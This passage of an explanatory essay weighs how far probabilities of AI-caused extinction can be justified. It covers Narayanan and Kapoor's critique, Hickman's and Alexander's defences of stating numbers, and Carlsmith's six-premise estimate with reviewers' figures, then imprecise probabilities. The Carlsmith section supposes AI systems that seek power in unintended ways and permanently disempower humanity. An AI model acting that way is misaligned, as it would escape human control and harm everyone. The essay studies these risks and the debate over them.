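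Restricting the subject to extinction would make the event easier to define, but it would exclude outcomes that many analysts consider similarly bad. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses definitions that include these outcomes by referring to a loss of value. One version is based on the value actually lost, so it can't be applied until the whole future has unfolded. Another is based on how far an event lowers the expected value of the future, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Observers can apply this version as soon as the event occurs, but they have to use their own probabilities, so two people with different frameworks could watch the same event and disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

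## The view that no estimate is justified well enough for public policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, ask what a government may act on, whereas Blee-Goldman asks what a perfect reasoner could know about the risk from AI. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* on 26 July 2024 in their newsletter, since renamed AI as Normal Technology. They argue that no existing estimate of extinction risk from AI has a justification that a government could offer to people who doubt the estimate. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they allow that companies may find them helpful.

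They first argue that stating a probability does not make it credible. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would believe it without seeing their evidence. They want readers to judge P(doom) estimates the same way.

### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic: induction from past frequencies, deduction from a theory, and personal judgement. All three work only if both sides share some assumptions about the world that neither can prove.

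Induction is more reliable the more closely the process behind a new case resembles the process behind past ones. The resemblance is very close for coin tosses, fairly close for car accidents and weaker for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even an event that looks unique belongs to some wider group. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much less like any past event. In their view, the main unknowns are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and proposed comparisons such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about either.

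Deduction doesn't need past cases if the theory is good enough. In the essay's example, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the thief is searching six known busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and only the jewel's location is uncertain. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the number of computations in a human brain, a number they also have to assume. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than the ones behind asteroid forecasts. Even a correct figure would help predict when such a system might arrive, but not whether people could control it.

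The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. People often have good reasons that they cannot put into words, so a strong track record on similar questions can sometimes take the place of an explanation. Correctly predicting several elections, however, does not make someone more credible when they predict an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a thought experiment about scoring to argue that a track record could hardly expose a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. When they read the reasons that participants gave in a large 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, they found speculation about what AI might do, not quantitative models.

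Even a good model would require some judgement. Bostrom has written that a risk estimate should allow for the chance that the assessment behind it is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and infer that the final figure must be a guess, because no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. Estimates of asteroid risk also involve this guess, but it matters little because astronomers can limit the error from what they leave out. The objection is strong only because nobody can yet do the same for AI.

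They also think combining many forecasts does not help much. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but keeps any bias that most of the forecasters share.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their argument empirical. They largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. A well-tested theory of how advanced AI behaves would provide the justification they demand, though they do not expect one soon. Screening, if it held, would be a much harder obstacle to overcome.

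### What a government owes the people it restricts

People act on hunches all the time, so the argument that governments should ignore weak estimates needs a further premise about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not restrict people's freedom because of a contested belief that reasonable people can reject. Citizens cannot ignore a law the way a gambler can ignore horse-racing odds he distrusts, so officials who base a law on a probability must be able to explain that probability, and they can get the explanation only from the forecaster. The need for an explanation is greater when a law burdens some people more than others. A ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would hurt the people and companies that benefit from them for the sake of reducing a risk they may not believe in.

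In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this premise is debatable but argue that events have supported it. In 2024, a California AI safety bill brought its opponents together. Some were companies protecting their interests, but in their experience many of the others thought the government was exceeding its authority on unconvincing grounds. This is evidence that people resist restrictions they find badly justified, which is a weaker claim than that the state has no right to impose them.

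Under this premise, a government also needs a stronger justification to restrict AI than to permit it. A person who fears dying because of AI could object that permitting it exposes them to danger, and that the belief that AI is safe is just as contested. Better forecasts would not settle whether the state owes this person the same justification it owes the people it restricts, because that disagreement is about political morality.

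Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that when experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. For example, Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept under that label, which puts their own limit near 0.015%.

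Narayanan and Kapoor accept other uses of forecasting in policy. AI milestones, such as scores on tests of ability or effects on the economy, arrive often enough for forecasters to build up a relevant record. The policies that depend on them, such as preparing for job losses, also restrict people less, so the forecasts need not convince every reasonable person. But the milestones are hard to define. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a combined probability of 96% that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought this definition too weak to matter for policy. They write that if they had believed the forecast in its ordinary meaning, they would have supported making a safe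 transition to such AI a global priority.

### Why they expect the estimates to be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are inflated as well as unreliable, partly because of selection bias in who makes them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear that the change will be for the worse. Within the AI safety community, they claim, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, and people with that concern may be more inclined to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose a bias shared by a group of election forecasters, but extinction forecasts can't be checked against a series of outcomes.

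The essay does not measure any of these effects, and selection can also work the other way. People who think a technology may kill everyone have a reason not to build it, and people whose living depends on building it have a reason to believe it is safe.

The other reason is how forecasts are scored. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Forecasters who give an event a probability of zero receive an infinite penalty if it occurs, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who has only a wide range in mind should report a figure towards its upper end.

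The penalty is a good reason to avoid estimates of zero, but it does not reward exaggeration in general. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000. The table shows the natural-log scores of a forecaster who gives that probability and of two forecasters who are wrong by a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
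| 1% | −4.6 | −0.01 | 0.0095 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | −0.0001 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | −13.8 | −0.000001 | 0.00036 |

The lowest forecast scores much worse in the rare case where the event happens, but over many such questions the highest forecast loses about 26 times as much. Forecasters who want the best average score therefore have no reason to exaggerate the probability, though those who fear a single terrible score might. That motive disappears with human extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the score.

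A footnote in the essay makes the point better. Forecasters who are unsure of a probability get the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the mean of their range, while the median may be closer to what most people would call their real belief. If a forecaster's range runs from 1 in a million to 10%, with equal weight on each factor of ten, the median is 0.03% and the mean is 0.87%, about 27 times higher. But the mean is also the correct probability of the event for someone with those beliefs, like the weighted average in Blee-Goldman's case. A forecaster who reports 0.87% has therefore not inflated the estimate, though a reader who takes it for the middle of the range will misunderstand it.

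Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and decline to examine them, arguing that people use high estimates to justify restrictions, so those who cite them bear the burden of proof. They say low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to defend restrictions. This is a fair rule for deciding who has to justify a restriction, but it cannot show that the estimates are too high, because that would require weighing the biases in both directions.

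### Hickman's case for stating a number

Molly Hickman of Metaculus replied to the essay within a month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that everybody makes claims about the future, and that people understand words like "negligible" in very different ways. A stated probability at least makes clear what the speaker means, though judging by Khan's 15%, listeners may still disagree about whether the number is large.

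Stating probabilities as numbers also makes it possible to work out how two people would respond to the same news. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the worrier 80%, so the sceptic has more to learn from it. Hickman has the sceptic rise to one in a thousand and the worrier to 10.2%. The sceptic's new figure breaks Bayes' rule, because an event given a 1% chance can raise another probability at most a hundredfold, in this case to one in 10,000. The corrected example still supports Hickman, since the two estimates would go from differing by a factor of 100,000 to differing by a factor of about 1,000. It also shows the value of writing the numbers down, because the mistake could not have been found in a verbal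 description.

Hickman's real-world example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it in December 2021, and the combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Newspaper headlines in the same weeks contradicted one another, and one on 9 February ruled out an invasion. The forecast was more useful than the headlines. However, it concerned a political event settled within eleven weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

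The two sides also disagree about what it means when estimates change. The 2024 essay warns that a repeat of the tournament might produce different numbers, while Hickman considers this an advantage because forecasts should follow events. Both can be right. Good evidence can justify a large change, as it did when the impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 rose sixtyfold. A change is a bad sign only if it comes from choosing different participants or wording the questions differently, and the essay mentions wording as one possible cause.

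Hickman argues that forecasters who keep being surprised by the pace of AI lose some credibility about where it leads. Kapoor has accepted this kind of test. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which he wrote with writers of a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, forecasts that existing benchmarks will probably reach their ceiling by 2028 and that AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. If the second forecast fails, his view of AI progress will lose credibility. Someone could still be right about the pace of progress and wrong about whether people will keep control, so forecasting milestones correctly is only indirect evidence of being right about extinction.

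### Uncertainty in both directions

The 2024 essay concludes that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how its authors could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander accepted their advice that governments should choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also do good if the risk is high. The comment does not claim that restrictions are right.

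Englander's objection does not affect the premise about legitimacy, since a restriction might lack justification even if it would work. It does count against the claim that restrictions are harmful, which is a prediction about AI and needs its own evidence. *AI as Normal Technology* gives some reasons for that prediction, chiefly that limiting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. But it also says that it is uncertain even whether a policy will help or harm, and a reader who accepts this cannot be very confident that restrictions would make things worse.

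Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter, raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. A probability is useful for policy only if it is clear which human actions it assumes. For asteroids, analysts can assume that nobody tries to deflect one. If they assumed a deflection that was certain to succeed, the risk would be almost zero, and a government might wrongly conclude that it didn't need to prepare. Climate researchers can also describe a future without deliberate cuts in emissions. Sharpe argued that AI has no such baseline. There would be no AI risk without human activity, and a realistic scenario of AI progress has to include progress in safety, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

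A P(doom) figure can mislead because it doesn't show whether the person who gave it thinks precautions would work. One person might think that AI would have a 50% chance of causing extinction if nobody took precautions, but that precautions have an 80% chance of removing the danger completely. Another might think that the chance is 10% and that precautions are useless. Both would report a P(doom) of 10%, but the first has a strong reason to support precautions and the second has none.

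Sharpe's conclusion that the probabilistic approach is useless for AI goes too far, because forecasters could estimate the probability of catastrophe separately under particular policies, such as a licensing law passed by a certain date, and a government could compare the estimates. Each estimate would still need justification, and the difference between two poorly supported estimates may be even harder to defend than either of them.

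### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position. They still place the 2024 essay among the foundational ones in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays. *AI as Normal Technology* repeats that AI risk probabilities have no meaningful foundation, and adds a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. It calls a risk "speculative" if its true value might be zero and further observation or research could show whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war, because they think the probability of nuclear war mostly reflects the openness of the future.

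Their example of a speculative risk is asteroid 2024 YR4, whose impact probability was among the best-supported figures ever calculated for a possible disaster. A risk can therefore be speculative in their sense and still have a well-justified probability. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project forecasters who expect much faster change, disputes treating speculative risks as a separate category.

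The 2025 essay also offers less hope of agreement than the word "speculative" suggests. According to the essay, research will probably test some of the assumptions behind misalignment, but evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences in worldview between the camps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devote a section to why they find a middle ground hard to reach.

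This view is compatible with taking the danger seriously. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan counted existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and welcomed research on them. He expected AI's large effects to take decades because many obstacles lie between a new capability and its use.

The premise about legitimacy has become more flexible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the two authors wrote in May 2026, grants that governments may sometimes restrict a technology before it has done any harm. Such a restriction needs a stronger justification if it also burdens people who would not be responsible for the harm, and a still stronger one if it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An official who applies this standard has to judge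 how likely the harm is, even if no one puts a number on it.

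## The view that a single probability is still the right summary

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it by Bayes' rule. They think that everyone who has to act relies on some odds, so they argue that it is better to write those odds down, check them for consistency and show them to other people. Someone can hold this view and still think that every published P(doom) is unreliable.

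### What actions and bets reveal

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without it causes 3. If the chance of rain is p, the average annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it. The two are equal when p is 25%, so a person with these preferences who takes the umbrella is acting as if the chance of rain were at least 25%, even if they never thought of a number. Similarly, Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that people who care about the distant future and try to influence it are often betting on it, whether or not they make a forecast.

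People's actions don't reveal the exact probability they assign to an event. Carrying an umbrella doesn't show whether someone puts the chance of rain at 30% or 90%, and an observer who doesn't know how much that person minds getting wet or carrying an umbrella can't infer anything about the probability. A government that takes no precautions against AI may think the danger is remote, or that the precautions would fail.

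Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets to argue that a person's odds should be consistent with one another. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee that person a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone gives both a statement and its denial a probability of 0.51. That person would pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they would spend $1.02 to receive $1.

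A bookmaker can also exploit someone whose probabilities for the parts of an event add up to less than their probability for the whole. Suppose they give an asteroid a 1% chance of hitting land, a 2% chance of hitting the sea and a 5% chance of hitting the Earth at all. The bookmaker sells them a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the asteroid hits the Earth. The bookmaker then buys two $100 tickets from them, one on land for $1 and one on the sea for $2, which leaves them down $2. If the asteroid misses, no ticket pays. If it hits, they collect $100 on one ticket and owe $100 on another, so they lose $2 either way.

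De Finetti called beliefs coherent if they do not allow a Dutch book, and incoherent otherwise. Anyone whose probabilities obey the usual laws is coherent in this sense. By their own probabilities, every fair bet has an average value of zero, so any collection of fair bets also averages zero. A collection that lost in every outcome would average less than zero, so it cannot be made up of bets they consider fair.

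Coherence does not determine which probabilities a person should have. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and survival at 99% is coherent, and so is a worrier who puts both at 50%. A bookmaker could buy a $100 ticket on extinction from the sceptic for $1 and sell it to the worrier for $50, but neither would be certain to lose money.

The betting is also artificial, partly because nobody could collect on a bet on extinction. Brad Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) describes the set-up as an ideal scenario in which people announce their odds and commit to bets of any size at those rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the link between degrees of belief and betting odds among the argument's assumptions. Someone who would buy the ticket for at most $1 and sell it for no less than $50 has no single price, so the bookmaker cannot use these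 trades to guarantee them a loss.

### Why Alexander prefers a number to a word

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends probabilities for events that happen only once, partly for Hickman's reason that words are vaguer than numbers. If experts say people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, the same words also describe the chance of reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, even though a trip to Andromeda would require breaking what looks like physical law. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. "Possible" is even vaguer, since it covers everything from one in a million to near certainty.

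Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence, and that listeners who want to know about the evidence can ask. He is responding to the common complaint that people who give a precise probability claim to know more than they do. In his example, one coin is known to be fair, another is probably biased but nobody knows which way, and a third may not be a coin at all but some unknown process with its outcomes sorted into "heads" and "tails". The right probability of heads is 50% for all three, even though the amount of evidence differs.

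The difference between the coins matters once evidence arrives. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is still 50% for the coin known to be fair. For a coin of unknown bias, an analyst who began with Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally likely, would say 11/12, or 92%. A Bayesian's full set of beliefs therefore contains more than the number they report. Two people who both give AI a 10% chance of causing extinction may revise that estimate very differently after the same news.

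Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, that estimate has properties that another figure, such as 38%, would lack. Events they rate at 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters reach similar figures, the estimate changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on such estimates would make better decisions over the years. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number a probability, and he asks readers to treat his own 20% estimate for AI destroying all humans before 2100 the same way.

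Alexander's 20% has few of those properties. Informed people do not arrive at similar figures for AI, and forecasts of extinction have no track record. He concedes part of this, writing that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment. The argument from Samotsvety's success depends on a track record, but his argument from clear communication doesn't, so the second argument applies to AI as well as to Mars.

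He adds that a person who knew nothing about AI should say 50%, and that people reject this figure because they know relevant facts, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. But even the 50% depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. Someone who divided it into three (extinction, permanent ruin without extinction, and neither) would give each a third.

### How Carlsmith reached 5%

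In an April 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

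He divides the route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. For each premise, the table also shows how the final estimate would change if that probability alone were ten points lower or higher.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
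| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
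| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Each probability summarises an argument. Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone uses a system. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the defeat of humanity. He would add a percentage point or two to the product of the six probabilities for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

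Changing the probability of any one premise by ten points does not move the result far, but raising the first five by ten points each gives 12.0%, and lowering them by the same amount gives 1.8%. Errors may well go in the same direction, because someone who is pessimistic about one premise is often pessimistic about the rest. When Carlsmith put in his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

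In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten points would produce such a figure, so he could have doubled his estimate without changing his mind dramatically about any of them.

### How the number of premises affects the result

Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every added premise lowers the product. For example, someone who never goes above 90% cannot get more than about 53% from six premises, however strong the case for each. People may also give later premises too low a probability because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. But using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

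As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak support, because he had tried to keep the versions consistent, and he himself doubts that the exercise removes much bias. He also restated the premises as reasons to expect safety. In a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger had raised the related concern that a 5% risk of disaster also means 95% confidence of avoiding it, which sounds much bolder.

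Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the report, objected to its structure because he thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. If survival needs six successes and a cautious estimator gives each a probability of at most 90%, the risk of disaster is at least 47%. If disaster needs six steps instead, the same limit keeps the risk at or below 53%. The choice of which outcome to break into steps is therefore part of the framework, and an estimator can make it without noticing.

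### What twelve reviewers made of the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to read the draft and answer the questions in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). Carlsmith published the answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The next table gives the reviewers' probabilities for premises 1, 3 and 5, and their overall estimates of catastrophe by 2070.

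| Reviewer | Premise 1: feasible by 2070 | Premise 3: safe systems much harder | Premise 5: humanity disempowered | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 95% | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
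| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | – | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The highest figure is almost four million times the lowest. Without the bottom two rows, the highest is still about 190 times the lowest. The reviewers did not all use the premises in the same way. Soares, for example, merged the later ones into a single step with a probability of 95%.

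Breaking the estimate into premises shows where people disagree. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the third premise a probability 400 times lower than Carlsmith's and the fifth one 80 times lower, and these two differences account for most of the gap between their totals. When one reader laughed at Thorstad's total in the comments on the reviews, another replied that very low probabilities are not wrong in principle, because anyone who spreads belief over millions of possibilities must give most of them a very low probability.

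Equal totals can also hide disagreement. The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070 but gave the fourth premise, serious damage, 95%. The engineer gave that premise 10% and thought the systems would very likely be built by then. If people built them tomorrow, Wallace's premises would imply a risk of about 17% and the engineer's about 2.5%.

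Ben Garfinkel's premises multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he had expected something closer to a couple of percent. Daniel Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%, partly because he distrusts arguments with many stages. Carlsmith agreed with Garfinkel that the long chain of premises may have biased the figures downwards. Someone who held both 0.4% and 2% for the same event would be open to a Dutch book, since a bookmaker could buy a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens from them for 40 cents and sell it back for $2. Coherence requires that person to give up one of the numbers, but it doesn't determine which.

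### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives the best-known single estimate, a chance of about 1 in 10 that unaligned AI will destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2120. Ord asks readers not to take such figures as precise or completely objective, because their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted by Aird 2020, who collected published estimates in a database).

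Read this way, Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI means the risk is closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 100 or to certainty, which covers roughly 3% to 30%. That can be precise enough for comparing dangers. Ord gives engineered pandemics about 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, and asteroids and comets about 1 in a million. Even if his figure for AI were ten times too high, AI would still rank far above asteroids.

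James Fodor disputed even the order of magnitude of Ord's estimate for AI. He put the risk at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, though he considered only one of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. That is still 500 times Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets, but only half Ord's estimate for nuclear war. A rough number can therefore be enough to rank AI above asteroids and comets but not to rank it against nuclear war. Fodor wrote that nobody has enough information for a sensible estimate, but he gave one to show how far he disagreed with Ord, a use of numbers that Bayesians recommend.

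### Disagreement between people and within one person

Critics can take the spread of estimates, from 0.00002% to 77%, as a sign that the evidence supports no number. The best Bayesian reply is that people can disagree even when each person's evidence supports a single value. For any one person, Bayes' rule turns a prior and a likelihood ratio into exactly one answer. Carlsmith's reviewers read the same report but brought different knowledge to it, and some may have reasoned badly. Similarly, two doctors who have seen different test results can give the same patient a 5% and a 40% risk without either misreading a test.

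Someone unsure which framework to use can also take a weighted average of the frameworks' results. If Carlsmith's low and high results, 1% and 40%, came from two rival frameworks, giving the high one a weight of 10% would produce an average of 4.9%, and a weight of 25% would produce 10.8%. The result is a single number, but the weights need a justification. If the evidence doesn't settle them, the average still depends on the choice of framework, though less visibly.

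The reply is also weaker when one person's own estimates differ. Carlsmith's central estimate moved by a factor of ten with his mood. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in 2019 that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. Aird reports that he then said, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Differences in evidence cannot explain such swings. A Bayesian might compare them to the readings of a poor bathroom scale, which vary even though the person on it has a definite weight. But we can't test a forecaster the way we can test a scale with an object of known weight, because no catastrophe has a known probability.

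Höltgen offers some support to both sides. He argues that every probability depends on a method of prediction, which includes a choice of what to leave out, so a probability that depends on a framework is still a probability. Even the odds for a die depend on assuming that the die is fair. He thinks calibration makes probabilities useful. Forecasts for a set of events are calibrated when they add up to the number of events that happen. A person who uses calibrated forecasts can predict how well their decisions will turn out overall, as long as they care about the events in the set equally. This works for a hundred forecasts of rain but offers little to someone facing extinction, which can happen only once and would matter more than all the other events they forecast combined.

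If two coherent people shared all their evidence and still reported 1% and 40%, a Bayesian who allows different priors would have to accept that both may be rational. Others hold that only one prior is rational, but they then have to say which one. Solomonoff tried to derive it from the length of programs, but the result depends on the choice of programming language.

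## The view that only a range of probabilities is warranted

Some philosophers and statisticians agree with Bayesians that probabilities are degrees of belief, but deny that evidence always supports a single number. They think that when the evidence is thin or unspecific, a reasonable person should hold an imprecise probability, a set or range of probabilities such as 10% to 80%. John Maynard Keynes held a related view in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes him denying that anyone could give a numerical value to the probability of every argument.

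*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against this view but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? There are no statistics about such people and no obvious symmetry, so 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary. Advocates of ranges also have more serious examples, such as the probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century.

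The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of the view, calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". He attributes the imprecision to the evidence, not to people being too slow or forgetful to find the right number. On this view, someone with unlimited computing power and the same evidence about the bag should also have a range, and so should Blee-Goldman's ideal reasoner.

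### What a single 50% hides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise belief to a committee. Each member has an ordinary set of probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The range for an event runs from the lowest probability any member gives it to the highest.

Suppose a committee of three considers a coin of unknown bias. Their priors are Beta(1, 9), Beta(5, 5) and Beta(9, 1), in the notation used for the bridges, with heads in place of collapses. The table shows the probability each member gives to heads on the next toss.

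| Tosses so far | Heads | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(5, 5) | Beta(9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 6 | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 55% | 59% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 59.5% | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The range shrinks from 80 percentage points to less than one. If the members had known that the coin was fair, they would all have said 50% before the first toss. A Bayesian with a single symmetrical prior says 50% for both coins. Joyce objects that this number describes the balance of the evidence but not its weight, meaning how much evidence there is.

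Alexander's answer was that the difference shows up once evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that it can't explain why a person might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin before then. Daniel Ellsberg made the same problem precise in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a range does, because red has a probability of exactly a third while blue could have anything from zero to two-thirds, and people may dislike bets whose odds they don't know.

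Another explanation for the pattern is that people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. Some experiments have also found the pattern less common than researchers usually assume.

Ignorance also doesn't single out 50% as the right probability, because the answer depends on which quantity we spread our uncertainty evenly over. Suppose all we know is that ice crystals take between one and three hours to fall through a cloud 3 km deep. If we treat equal intervals of time alike, the chance that they take less than two hours is 50%. But the same crystals fall at between 1 and 3 km per hour, and if we treat equal intervals of speed alike, the chance is 75%. Using a set of probabilities lets us include both answers instead of choosing one.

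### What 1,000 cases show when 100 are missing

The economist Charles Manski arrived at ranges through statistics. In his method, partial identification, an analyst first reports what the data imply without added assumptions, then shows how much each assumption narrows the range. Stronger assumptions narrow it more, but fewer people will believe them, a tradeoff Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

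For example, suppose a regulator wants to know how many of 1,000 industrial installations had an accident last year. The owners of 900 reply and report accidents at 18 of them. The owners of the other 100 don't reply. The accident rate for all 1,000 is then between 1.8%, if none of those 100 had an accident, and 11.8%, if all of them did.

| Assumption about the 100 missing installations | Accident rate for all 1,000 |
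|---|---|
| None | 1.8% to 11.8% |
| They had accidents at least as often as the others | 2.0% to 11.8% |
| They had accidents at least as often, but no more than five times as often | 2.0% to 2.8% |
| They had accidents exactly as often | 2.0% |

The assumption that owners with something to hide are less likely to answer is plausible. The limit of five times is harder to defend, though it accounts for most of the narrowing of the range. The last assumption gives a single number, and readers of a report that gave only "2%" would not know that assumption had been made.

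A larger survey with the same share of missing answers would not narrow the range. With 10,000 installations and 1,000 owners who did not respond, the range without assumptions would still be ten percentage points wide. In the smaller survey, visiting 50 of the 100 owners who did not respond would halve the width of the range.

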